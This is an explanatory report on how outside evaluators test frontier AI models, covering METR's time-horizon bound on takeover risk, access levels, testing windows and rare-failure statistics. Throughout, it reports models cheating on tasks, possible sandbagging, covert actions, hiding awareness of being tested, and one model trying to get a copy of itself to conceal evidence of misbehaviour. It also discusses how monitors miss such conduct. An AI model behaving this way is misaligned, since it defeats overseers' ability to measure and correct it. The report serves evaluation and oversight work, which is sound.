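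METR then looked for reasons why the figure might be too low. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the model's 14 cheating runs as successes instead of failures raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. METR also tried OpenAI's coding agent software, which did worse than METR's.

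METR made the forecast with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing data to see how much the result varies. For each sample, it calculated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving and where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stood. It moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release, and then projected that growth forward. As the worst case for each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one projection in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its bound.

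Finally, METR compared the bound with what the two dangers would require. A tenfold speed-up would probably need almost complete automation of engineering, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. A model with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail half of all 20-hour tasks. Models also did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when managing the stock of a vending machine. METR concluded that, if the trend held, the risk of OpenAI's models causing an AI takeover over the next six months was very low.

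The comparison with the two dangers is a judgement and can't be checked like the arithmetic before it, because METR had no measurement of the time horizon at which research would speed up tenfold. The worst case also holds only under certain conditions.

METR's forecast assumed that OpenAI would have no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. METR had been making such projections for only about eight months, so nobody knew how well they worked.

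The bound also depended on assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI stated that the measured capabilities fitted the growth in its training compute, and that it had told METR of any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. METR did not verify these statements. The bound did not cover other risks, such as help with biological weapons. An evaluator in virology would need a separate forecast, and might have no long-running measure to base it on.

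### How the bound held up

The bound held for OpenAI's models. METR added GPT-5.4 to its page on 10 April 2026, and the model's estimate of about 6 hours, with cheating counted as failure, was less than half the projected worst case. This is the fair comparison because METR's forecast also counted cheating as failure. Without that correction, the estimate was 13 hours, almost equal to the worst case.

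METR made the forecast on the old tasks and measured GPT-5.4 on the new ones, which complicates the check but does not reverse its result. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. If the forecast had risen by similar proportions, its worst case would have been between 15 and 21 hours. Subtracting 20% for the statistical correction in March still leaves at least 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.4. In June METR put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40, but did not consider the measurement robust.

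The forecast would have been much less safe as a guide to other developers. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by early March 2026 METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but less than two months later she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR had based its bound only on the growth of OpenAI's models, so Opus 4.6 did not break it, but anyone who had applied the bound to the whole industry would have had almost no margin left a month before April.

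METR's tests were also running out of difficult tasks. In November 2025, it calculated the score of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. The score was about 10 hours, less than METR's projected worst case. By May 2026, with the larger task set, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It might therefore have struggled to distinguish a model that exceeded a 20-hour bound from one that came close to it.

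The faster growth that METR reported in November 2026 would have changed the forecast, which covers about seven months, from the backdated start in September 2025 to April 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, 2 hours 42 minutes becomes 5 hours 24 minutes. With the faster doubling time of 3.6 months, it becomes more than 10 hours, so the central forecast would have been close to the old worst case. At that faster rate, starting from the top of the confidence interval gives about 22 hours, which is above METR's bound.

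How surprising the 3.6-month doubling time (about 110 days) is depends on the years used for comparison. In January 2026, METR's enlarged task set already gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues also used new, harder tasks, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Evaluators should probably give forecasts based on more than one of these rates.

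There is also evidence that the condition about trend breaks failed at Anthropic. A METR assessment from November 2026, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, but METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. The change seems to have begun around the time METR was making its forecast for OpenAI. Outsiders who see only released models are likely to notice such a change months late, whereas the developer's staff may see it in their own experiments.

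A bound should therefore have an expiry date, and the developer should agree to report anything that might invalidate it sooner. METR's projection had already expired when METR published its next report on an OpenAI model in late June 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows by half in about nine weeks and more than triples in six months. An evaluator who relies on a six-month bound therefore needs to schedule the next full test well before the bound expires.

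## Agreeing what evaluators can see and use

Before testing a release, an evaluator has to agree with the developer on what the evaluator's staff can see and use. The EU Code calls for "adequate access" but leaves the details open. The evaluator should start from the conclusions it hopes to reach, because each depends on particular kinds of access. For example, showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability takes different evidence from showing that it behaves honestly.

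*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and see only the outputs. Grey-box access lets them see or change some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see and change all of them. The paper treats information about the model and the length of the test as separate from depth of access, since a developer may be generous with one and strict with another.

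### Versions, written reasoning and token budgets

An evaluator needs the final checkpoint to draw firm conclusions about the released model, and a version with safeguards off to tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to. Earlier checkpoints can also show whether a bad tendency appeared during training. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, meaning one with safeguards off (METR, 2026).

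Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. The raw version helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused, or underperformed on purpose. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, and it found many cases of cheating.

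A model's raw reasoning is limited evidence even when the evaluator can see it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 runs with visible reasoning, reading 30 by hand and using an automated monitor on the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, all false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could miss a model that wrote its intention down. Still, without raw reasoning, METR would have had to rely mostly on comparisons with other benchmarks and with OpenAI's own expectations.

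OpenAI supplied this reasoning through a connection without "zero data retention", so it could keep METR's prompts and the model's outputs. An evaluator in that position has to choose between reading the reasoning and keeping its tasks secret. None of the 81 runs used tasks from HCAST, METR's largest set, though METR did not say why. Evaluators should ask for raw reasoning and zero retention on the same connection. If the developer has signed the EU Code, they can cite its rule on storing prompts.

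Evaluators can claim that a score reflects the most a model can do only if the token budget was large enough. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget probably would not have changed the result much. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, as they were in the UK institute's test at 100 million tokens, the evaluator cannot say what the model is unable to do.

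A rate limit, the cap on tokens per minute, can restrict a test just as much. A thousand runs at 32 million tokens each would use up to 32 billion tokens, which would take more than 53 hours at 10 million tokens per minute, even without interruptions. Short tasks use far less than their full budget, but evaluators should still do this calculation before they accept a limit, especially if other testers share it.

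Advice from the developer can also keep evaluators from underestimating a model. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software.

### Fine-tuning, output probabilities and activations

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, here on examples the evaluator chooses. It shows whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. If a little extra training brings the ability back, it was only hidden. Without fine-tuning, an evaluator cannot rule out that a customer allowed to retrain the model, or a thief who stole it, could restore the ability. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore recommends this access wherever users can fine-tune a model themselves, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Evaluators need a fine-tuning service without filters, because one that rejects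 harmful training examples would block the test.

Output probabilities help with rare behaviour. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular response gives the chance that the model will produce that response:

P(response) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries. A service that handles that request a million times would give the answer about 100 times. An evaluator who can only sample the model's answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once, while an evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs can calculate the rate directly.

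The calculation covers only the wordings that the evaluator thinks of, and a model can express the same harmful answer in many ways. If the model reasons first, the probability of its answer also depends on that reasoning. The method therefore works best for multiple-choice questions and other short answers. It also makes scores on these questions less noisy, so the evaluator learns more in a short testing window. Without output probabilities, an evaluator with a few hundred samples cannot show that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 uses.

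A model's activations can contain information that does not appear in its written output. An evaluator with access to them might train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that appears when the model represents its situation as a test. An evaluator who sees only text cannot distinguish a model that does not recognise a test from one that recognises it but does not say so, and therefore cannot claim that evaluation awareness had no effect on the results.

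### Evidence that deeper access finds more

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, partly because evaluators can try only a small share of possible inputs. According to Charnock and colleagues, two 2025 studies, by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that tampering with a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses entirely. But the evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

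*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, gives more recent figures from a joint project with OpenAI in which Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions, meaning hidden misbehaviour, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

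This is strong evidence because the experimenters changed what the model had written about its situation, and its behaviour changed in the expected direction. An evaluator who could not edit the reasoning would have recorded a rate of 13.2%, little more than half the 24.2% found without those passages. However, nobody knows whether 24.2% is the rate in ordinary use, because a model may also react to reasoning that someone else has altered.

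Anthropic used probes on its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Another Anthropic technique, which translates activations into readable text, found such signs 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned it. Both methods can be wrong, so these figures are estimates, but they make it hard to treat the lack of any mention in the written reasoning as proof that a model mistook a test for real use.

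Apollo Research concludes that evaluators looking for deception need access to at least raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, relevant tools and activations. They may also need a steerable version, in which the developer can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. When Anthropic suppressed this representation in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

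Apollo also proposes parity, under which outside evaluators get equivalents of whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they are unnecessary or that something else works equally well. This is probably its most useful recommendation for a negotiation. If the developer's own staff relied on activations, the evaluator doesn't have to prove in the abstract that they matter, and the developer can hardly object that the method is impractical. But outsiders gain nothing from parity where the developer's own testing is shallow.

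Apollo has an interest in better access to models, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic. The argument is weaker for some other risks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model understands virology will usually learn more from fine-tuning it and testing a version with the safeguards off than from using a probe for evaluation awareness.

### Information about the model

Evaluators also need facts that they cannot get from testing. The table lists four kinds, following Charnock and colleagues' categories.

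| Information | Question it helps answer | Conclusion that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training: sensitive topics included or left out, areas of safety training, any training on written reasoning | Is a low score due to missing knowledge? Does the reasoning reflect what the model is doing? | The model shows no sign of hiding its intentions |
| Deployment settings: system prompt, tools, sampling settings | Does the test resemble the product? | The result applies to what customers will use |
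| Internal results: methods, sample sizes, conflicting findings | Did the developer's staff see something that outsiders missed? | The result agrees with the other known evidence |
| Safeguards: filter design, error rates, known weaknesses | Where would a well-informed attacker aim? | The safeguards withstand an expert attack |

A developer can supply each kind of information in more or less detail. For internal results, it might confirm that they don't contradict the evaluator's findings, describe its methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts. In early 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

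Developers have been most open about safeguards and least open about training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their filters, the scores these filters assign, and their documented weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than basic facts about training data.

### Developer assurances

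Evaluators cannot check some of this information and have to decide whether to accept the developer's word. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the review of the model's reasoning was misleading. METR removed the checklist's specific wording from the published report, so the public could not judge the answers in detail. METR's Lucas Sato said none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

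METR's six-month bound relied on some of the assurances OpenAI gave about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR published a summary of the full list. The table pairs OpenAI's statements with the conclusions that depend on them.

| What OpenAI stated | What METR concluded with its help |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The model's training was unlikely to have made METR's results misleading |
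| The capabilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model was unlikely to be much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any techniques and tools known to improve performance drastically | The time horizon was not a serious underestimate |
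| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI |
| It shared confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's forecast | The 20-hour bound was reasonable |

METR assumed all of these statements were true without verifying them. The measured time horizon did not depend on them, since METR ran those tasks itself, but its reading of the 81 runs did. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious remarks out of its written reasoning, finding no such remarks would have meant very little.

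An honest assurance can also be wrong, because "no known evidence" depends on who in the company looked for it, and when. According to METR's record of the evaluation, OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November 2025 and told METR which checkpoint was final on 11 November. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, so METR should ideally repeat its tests. A developer should therefore date each assurance, name the checkpoint it covers and confirm it again after any change.

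For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a longer METR questionnaire and shared incidents from its internal use of the model. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious problems. A later model with fewer reported incidents might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-release test, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

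Written answers are weaker still after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to The Decoder, METR argued afterwards that independent investigators of such an incident need to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels, and suggest when each might be suitable.

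| Level | Access to the model | Information | Release it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, safeguards-off versions, raw reasoning and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, tools, main training topics, statements about internal tests, filter design and performance | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | AL1 plus unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed settings and descriptions of internal test methods | A significant jump in capability |
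| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and filters, and custom training objectives | Detailed training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than ordinary customers get. The paper considers AL1 the minimum that the EU Code requires for frontier models, and considers that developers could already offer AL2 without significant security risks. These are the paper's interpretations of the Code, which does not use the levels. AL3 may also be appropriate where technical protections make white-box access safe enough.

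Evaluators should list the specific access they need in a contract, as well as naming a level, because definitions of the levels differ. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI, uses the same three labels but places raw reasoning and system prompts at AL2, so an evaluator who accepted AL1 under that definition could lose both. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access but leave it out of their list for AL2. An evaluator who needs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness should therefore ask for activations by name.

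Extensive access of one kind rarely makes up for a lack of another. A complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, but white-box access makes one easier to find. Deeper access also takes more time to use, so giving evaluators access to the model's activations for three days may achieve very little.

### Leaks, theft and staff time

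Developers have good reasons to limit access. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would be useful to criminals. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally reveal one developer's trade secrets to another.

METR (2026) describes two incidents that show the risk of leaks is real. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. A researcher had left the key on a personal server, in an AI-written application whose login check had silently failed. METR missed the theft partly because its normal work uses so many tokens and causes so many misleading rate-limit errors. The developer had donated the credits, so no bill or spending limit revealed the theft.

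In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly to gain access to frontier models. A flaw in one of these systems exposed unpublished data, which mistakenly included outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. In March this was because the researcher had no access to sensitive models, which METR keeps separate from the rest of its work. In May that separation had failed, and the outcome was partly luck. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto isolated systems and added alerts for unusual spending.

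METR (2026) also limits what its own staff know. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can prompt the model or see its outputs. This is least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their task requires. Developers can apply the same rule with accounts that expire when the test ends.

Theft of the weights is a more serious danger, but evaluators rarely need a copy of them. In 2023 Meta distributed the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and they soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Evaluators can instead use a controlled interface, which keeps the model on the developer's servers and returns only the agreed outputs or activations. Some risk remains, since researchers showed in 2024 that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. For the most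 sensitive tests and documents, the evaluator's staff can work in a secure room at the developer's offices.

Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, rate each type of access against risks such as model theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rate ordinary prompting among the least risky types overall, but high for finding ways around safeguards. They rate reading a model's internals high for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals is the riskiest type, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation and lasting unauthorised access.

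The paper calls these ratings indicative, and the last one needs some care because its category includes both fine-tuning and full control of the weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers cannot tamper with the version that customers use, and the developer can remove much of the danger by deleting the copy afterwards.

Some recommended protections conflict with the evaluator's need to keep its test questions secret. Hurel and colleagues, for example, advise developers to log sessions and review patterns of queries, which could expose the questions. One compromise is to log who connected, when, and how many tokens they used, but not the prompts or answers unless both sides agree to investigate an incident.

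Newer techniques could protect both sides' secrets. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that could run the evaluator's questions on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a fact about something like its training data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues expect that both tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, evaluators should treat both tools as a possible addition to controlled interfaces and contracts.

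The demand on staff time is a more serious concern. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's staff had about ten days to set up two checkpoints with visible reasoning, answer the checklist and warn METR about the bug. A single contact person and a shared standard such as AEF-1 can reduce negotiation. Much of the work of building a secure interface can be reused for the next release, so the first deep evaluation is likely to take the most staff time.

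### Two model access requests

For a major release, an evaluator could ask for roughly AL2 plus activations. Other parts of the contract would cover the testing window, publication terms and access to separate parts of the product.

1. The developer provides the final checkpoint, an earlier checkpoint, a safeguards-off version and the last model that the evaluator fully tested.
2. All versions show their raw reasoning, on a connection where the developer keeps neither prompts nor outputs.
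3. The evaluator gets at least 32 million tokens per attempt on long tasks, or more if scores are still rising, and a rate limit that it does not share with other testers. The developer also supplies its best guidance on tools and settings.
4. The evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy without content filters, and the developer deletes the copy after the test.
5. The evaluator can change the sampling settings and see output probabilities and activations, through a controlled interface or in a secure room.
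6. If the developer's staff used a version that suppresses the model's awareness of tests, the evaluator gets an equivalent.
7. The developer describes the sensitive topics in the training data, any training on written reasoning, the system prompt, the tools, and the design and known weaknesses of the safeguards.
8. The developer shares its internal test methods and results, including any that conflict with each other.
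9. A named senior employee signs the assurances, which identify the final checkpoint, and reports any change within two working days.
10. The evaluator names everyone who will have access and protects their accounts with hardware keys. The developer logs connections and token use but not content, and all access expires on an agreed date. Each side reports a suspected breach within 24 hours.
11. If the developer refuses an item, it gives a reason in writing, and the evaluator states which conclusions it can no longer draw.

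For a minor update, a shorter request is usually enough:

1. The developer provides the updated model and its predecessor, each with raw reasoning and a safeguards-off version.
2. The evaluator gets the same token budget and settings as in the last full test, so that it can compare the results.
3. The developer lists every change to the training, system prompt, tools and safeguards, and shares its own results for both models.
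4. A named employee confirms that the developer has put no new training pressure on the model's reasoning, made no unusually large increase in training compute and found no evidence that the update is more dangerous.
5. If the test or the list of changes reveals a material difference, the developer grants the access in the longer request before release.

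## Setting the testing window and fixing the version

Even deep access is of little use if the evaluator has it for only a few days or tests a version that the developer then replaces. The contract therefore has to specify the version that the findings will cover and the length of the testing window, which runs from the evaluator's first access to the deadline for findings. Evaluators want to start early and to test the final checkpoint, but that checkpoint often does not exist until shortly before release.

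### The stages of a test

A test of an AI agent usually has six stages. The evaluator's engineers first connect to the model, confirm that they have the agreed version and measure the rate limit. They then try a few tasks to find broken tools and missing files. During elicitation, they tune the prompts, tools and settings before starting the main runs, which produce the data. People then read the failed and suspicious runs to decide whether the model lacked the ability, refused, cheated or hit a technical fault. The last stage is reporting, which includes time for the developer to check the draft for confidential material.

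The table shows one reasonable way to divide windows of three lengths, in working days.

| Stage | 20 days | 10 days | 5 days | Effect of cutting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hard to cut |
| Trial runs | 2 | 1 | 0 | Faults appear during the main runs |
| Elicitation | 5 | 2 | 0 | Old settings may underestimate the new model |
| Main runs | 6 | 3 | 2 | Rare failures go unseen |
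| Checking failures | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cheating and faults distort the scores |
| Reporting | 3 | 1 | 1 | Findings stay preliminary |

When time is short, evaluators usually give up designing new tests first. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests, adapt old ones, build their own agent software or repeat failed runs. They rely instead on basic prompting and public benchmarks, which reveal obvious problems and give a rough idea of capability. More staff would help with some of this, but evaluators would still have to choose the settings before starting the main runs.

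A short test can still be useful if the evaluator already has suitable tasks and asks a narrow question. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model for three working days. The institute examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when working inside an AI company, and found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for each of two earlier Claude models for which the institute had results. A difference that large is detectable even in a small sample. However, the institute tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no other routes to harm.

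Cutting the time for reading transcripts can damage an evaluation more than cutting the number of runs. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, including when a model extracts hidden source code that reveals the expected answer, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. An evaluator who accepted the automatic scores would have counted those attempts as successes and published a figure of more than 270 hours, over 20 times the standard result.

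Haste also affects developers' own tests. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence its own test, but thought the risk was small for this model. A month after release, better cheating detection led Anthropic to lower the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. The correction was trivial, but the company could not have known that without checking.

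### How long evaluators have had

Few public documents give both the date access began and how long the evaluator spent testing. The table lists the two separately.

| Model | Evaluator | Access began | Time spent testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days before release | 7 days at most | Evaluator's report |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | Not stated | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Compilation |
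| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 4 weeks before release | 3 weeks | Evaluator's report, system card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK institute | 7 days before release | Less than a week | System card, Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 15 days before release | 2 weeks | Compilation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK institute | Not stated | 8 days | Compilation |
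| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK institute | Not stated | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo | 12 days before release | Not stated | System card |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | Compilation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluator's report |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | Not stated | 10 business days of access | Evaluator's report |

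The rows marked "Compilation" come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, a list of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so these rows are less certain than the others. According to the same list, the US government's CAISI had one week each to test Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

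OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for o3 and METR's report gives three weeks. These probably describe the same period, since the figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six working days. A contract should therefore state the window in working days. The count should start when the evaluator completes its first successful run on the agreed version, because the evaluator can't test with an account that doesn't work yet.

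Evaluators can have less time to work than the access period suggests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, and its work took three weeks. By miclchen's account, the first checkpoint arrived on 10 July, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The access period included the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example, but METR had to deliver its first results several days before the period ended.

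Companies' answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute suggest that some evaluators get longer. OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had received was two to three weeks, Google said three to five weeks and xAI said more than five. These are maximums, so they are little guide to what a typical evaluator gets. Google and xAI didn't name their evaluators, so no known outside party can confirm those two companies' figures.

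The table shows no sign that testing windows are getting longer. The longest window with clear dates is still GPT-5's, from August 2025. Little information about the newest models is public. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the access in some detail but gives no dates, and the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* ends with Claude Opus 5.5 and has no entry for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

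### Why Apollo did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently said that it seemed to be in an evaluation, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment.

Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In the summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

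The UK institute found that the same model mentioned being in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two earlier Claude models. The rate depends on how artificial the situations look, so this result is consistent with Apollo's observation. The institute also showed pairs of conversations to Opus 4.6 and asked which one was an evaluation. It chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than its predecessors, so it may have recognised more tests than it mentioned.

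More time would have helped Apollo build new experiments, but Apollo might still have reached the same conclusion, because evaluation awareness has no settled remedy. The decision nonetheless compares well with the one four months earlier, when Apollo published preliminary findings after less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model reports that Sonnet 4.5 used strategic deception in 0% of cases, against up to 12% for the comparison models. Apollo added that it could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, a caveat readers could easily forget while remembering the 0%.

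A contract should let the evaluator report that it reached no conclusion, and require the developer to publish that result with the others, as Anthropic did here. The developer should then treat the risk as untested when it decides whether to release the model.

### What a series of clean runs can show

A short window particularly limits what an evaluator can conclude about rare failures. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent n times and sees no failure. If each run has the same chance p of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

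(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a series with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6. At 95% confidence, the numerator rises to 4.7 with one observed failure and 6.3 with two.

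Suppose each run takes 8 hours and the rate limit allows 200 runs at a time. The evaluator can then complete three batches, or 600 runs, a day.

| Window | Setup | Runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | 4,200 | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) |
| 7 days | 3 days | 2,400 | 0.125% (1 in 800) |
| 28 days | None | 16,800 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |
| 28 days | 3 days | 15,000 | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
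| 50 days | None | 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Three days of setup raise the bound by 75% in the one-week window but by 12% in the four-week window. These figures are optimistic because they assume no time is spent on elicitation, checking or reporting. In the 20-day plan above, the main runs take six working days, or eight calendar days if they continue over a weekend. Eight days allow 4,800 runs and a bound of about 0.06%, only slightly lower than the bound from one week of uninterrupted runs.

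The evaluator could also run more agents at once. Reaching 1 in 10,000 in four days would take 2,500 parallel runs. At 5 million tokens per run, that would require about 26 million tokens per minute, compared with 2 million for 200 runs. It is usually cheaper to do the setup before the window opens, using one of the developer's public models on the same connection.

An upper bound of 0.07% on the failure rate is compatible with anywhere from zero to 700 failures a day in a service that handles a million such runs daily.

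The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities, where the evaluator counts successes. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent 16 attempts at a simulated hacking exercise, and all of them failed. When the company later ran 30 attempts, one succeeded. This was not surprising, because after 16 straight failures the success rate could still be as high as about 17% (the rule of three, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 19%). An evaluator with time for only 16 attempts should not report that a model cannot do a task.

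### When the rule of three fails

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the model will meet in use. An evaluator can get 4,200 runs by repeating 20 scenarios 210 times each, but whether the model misbehaves may depend mostly on the scenario. In the worst case, those runs are only as informative as 20 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%, roughly 200 times higher than for 4,200 independent runs. With a fixed number of runs, the evaluator should normally add scenarios rather than repeat existing ones.

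Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 show how a large number of prompts can mislead. The company ran about 52,000 prompts from a set of hand-built situations that gave the model opportunities for misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. In the half with extended written reasoning, the model never acted deceptively, and the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 8,700. In the other half it did so twice, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 4,100. These figures describe only that set of situations, and Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test.

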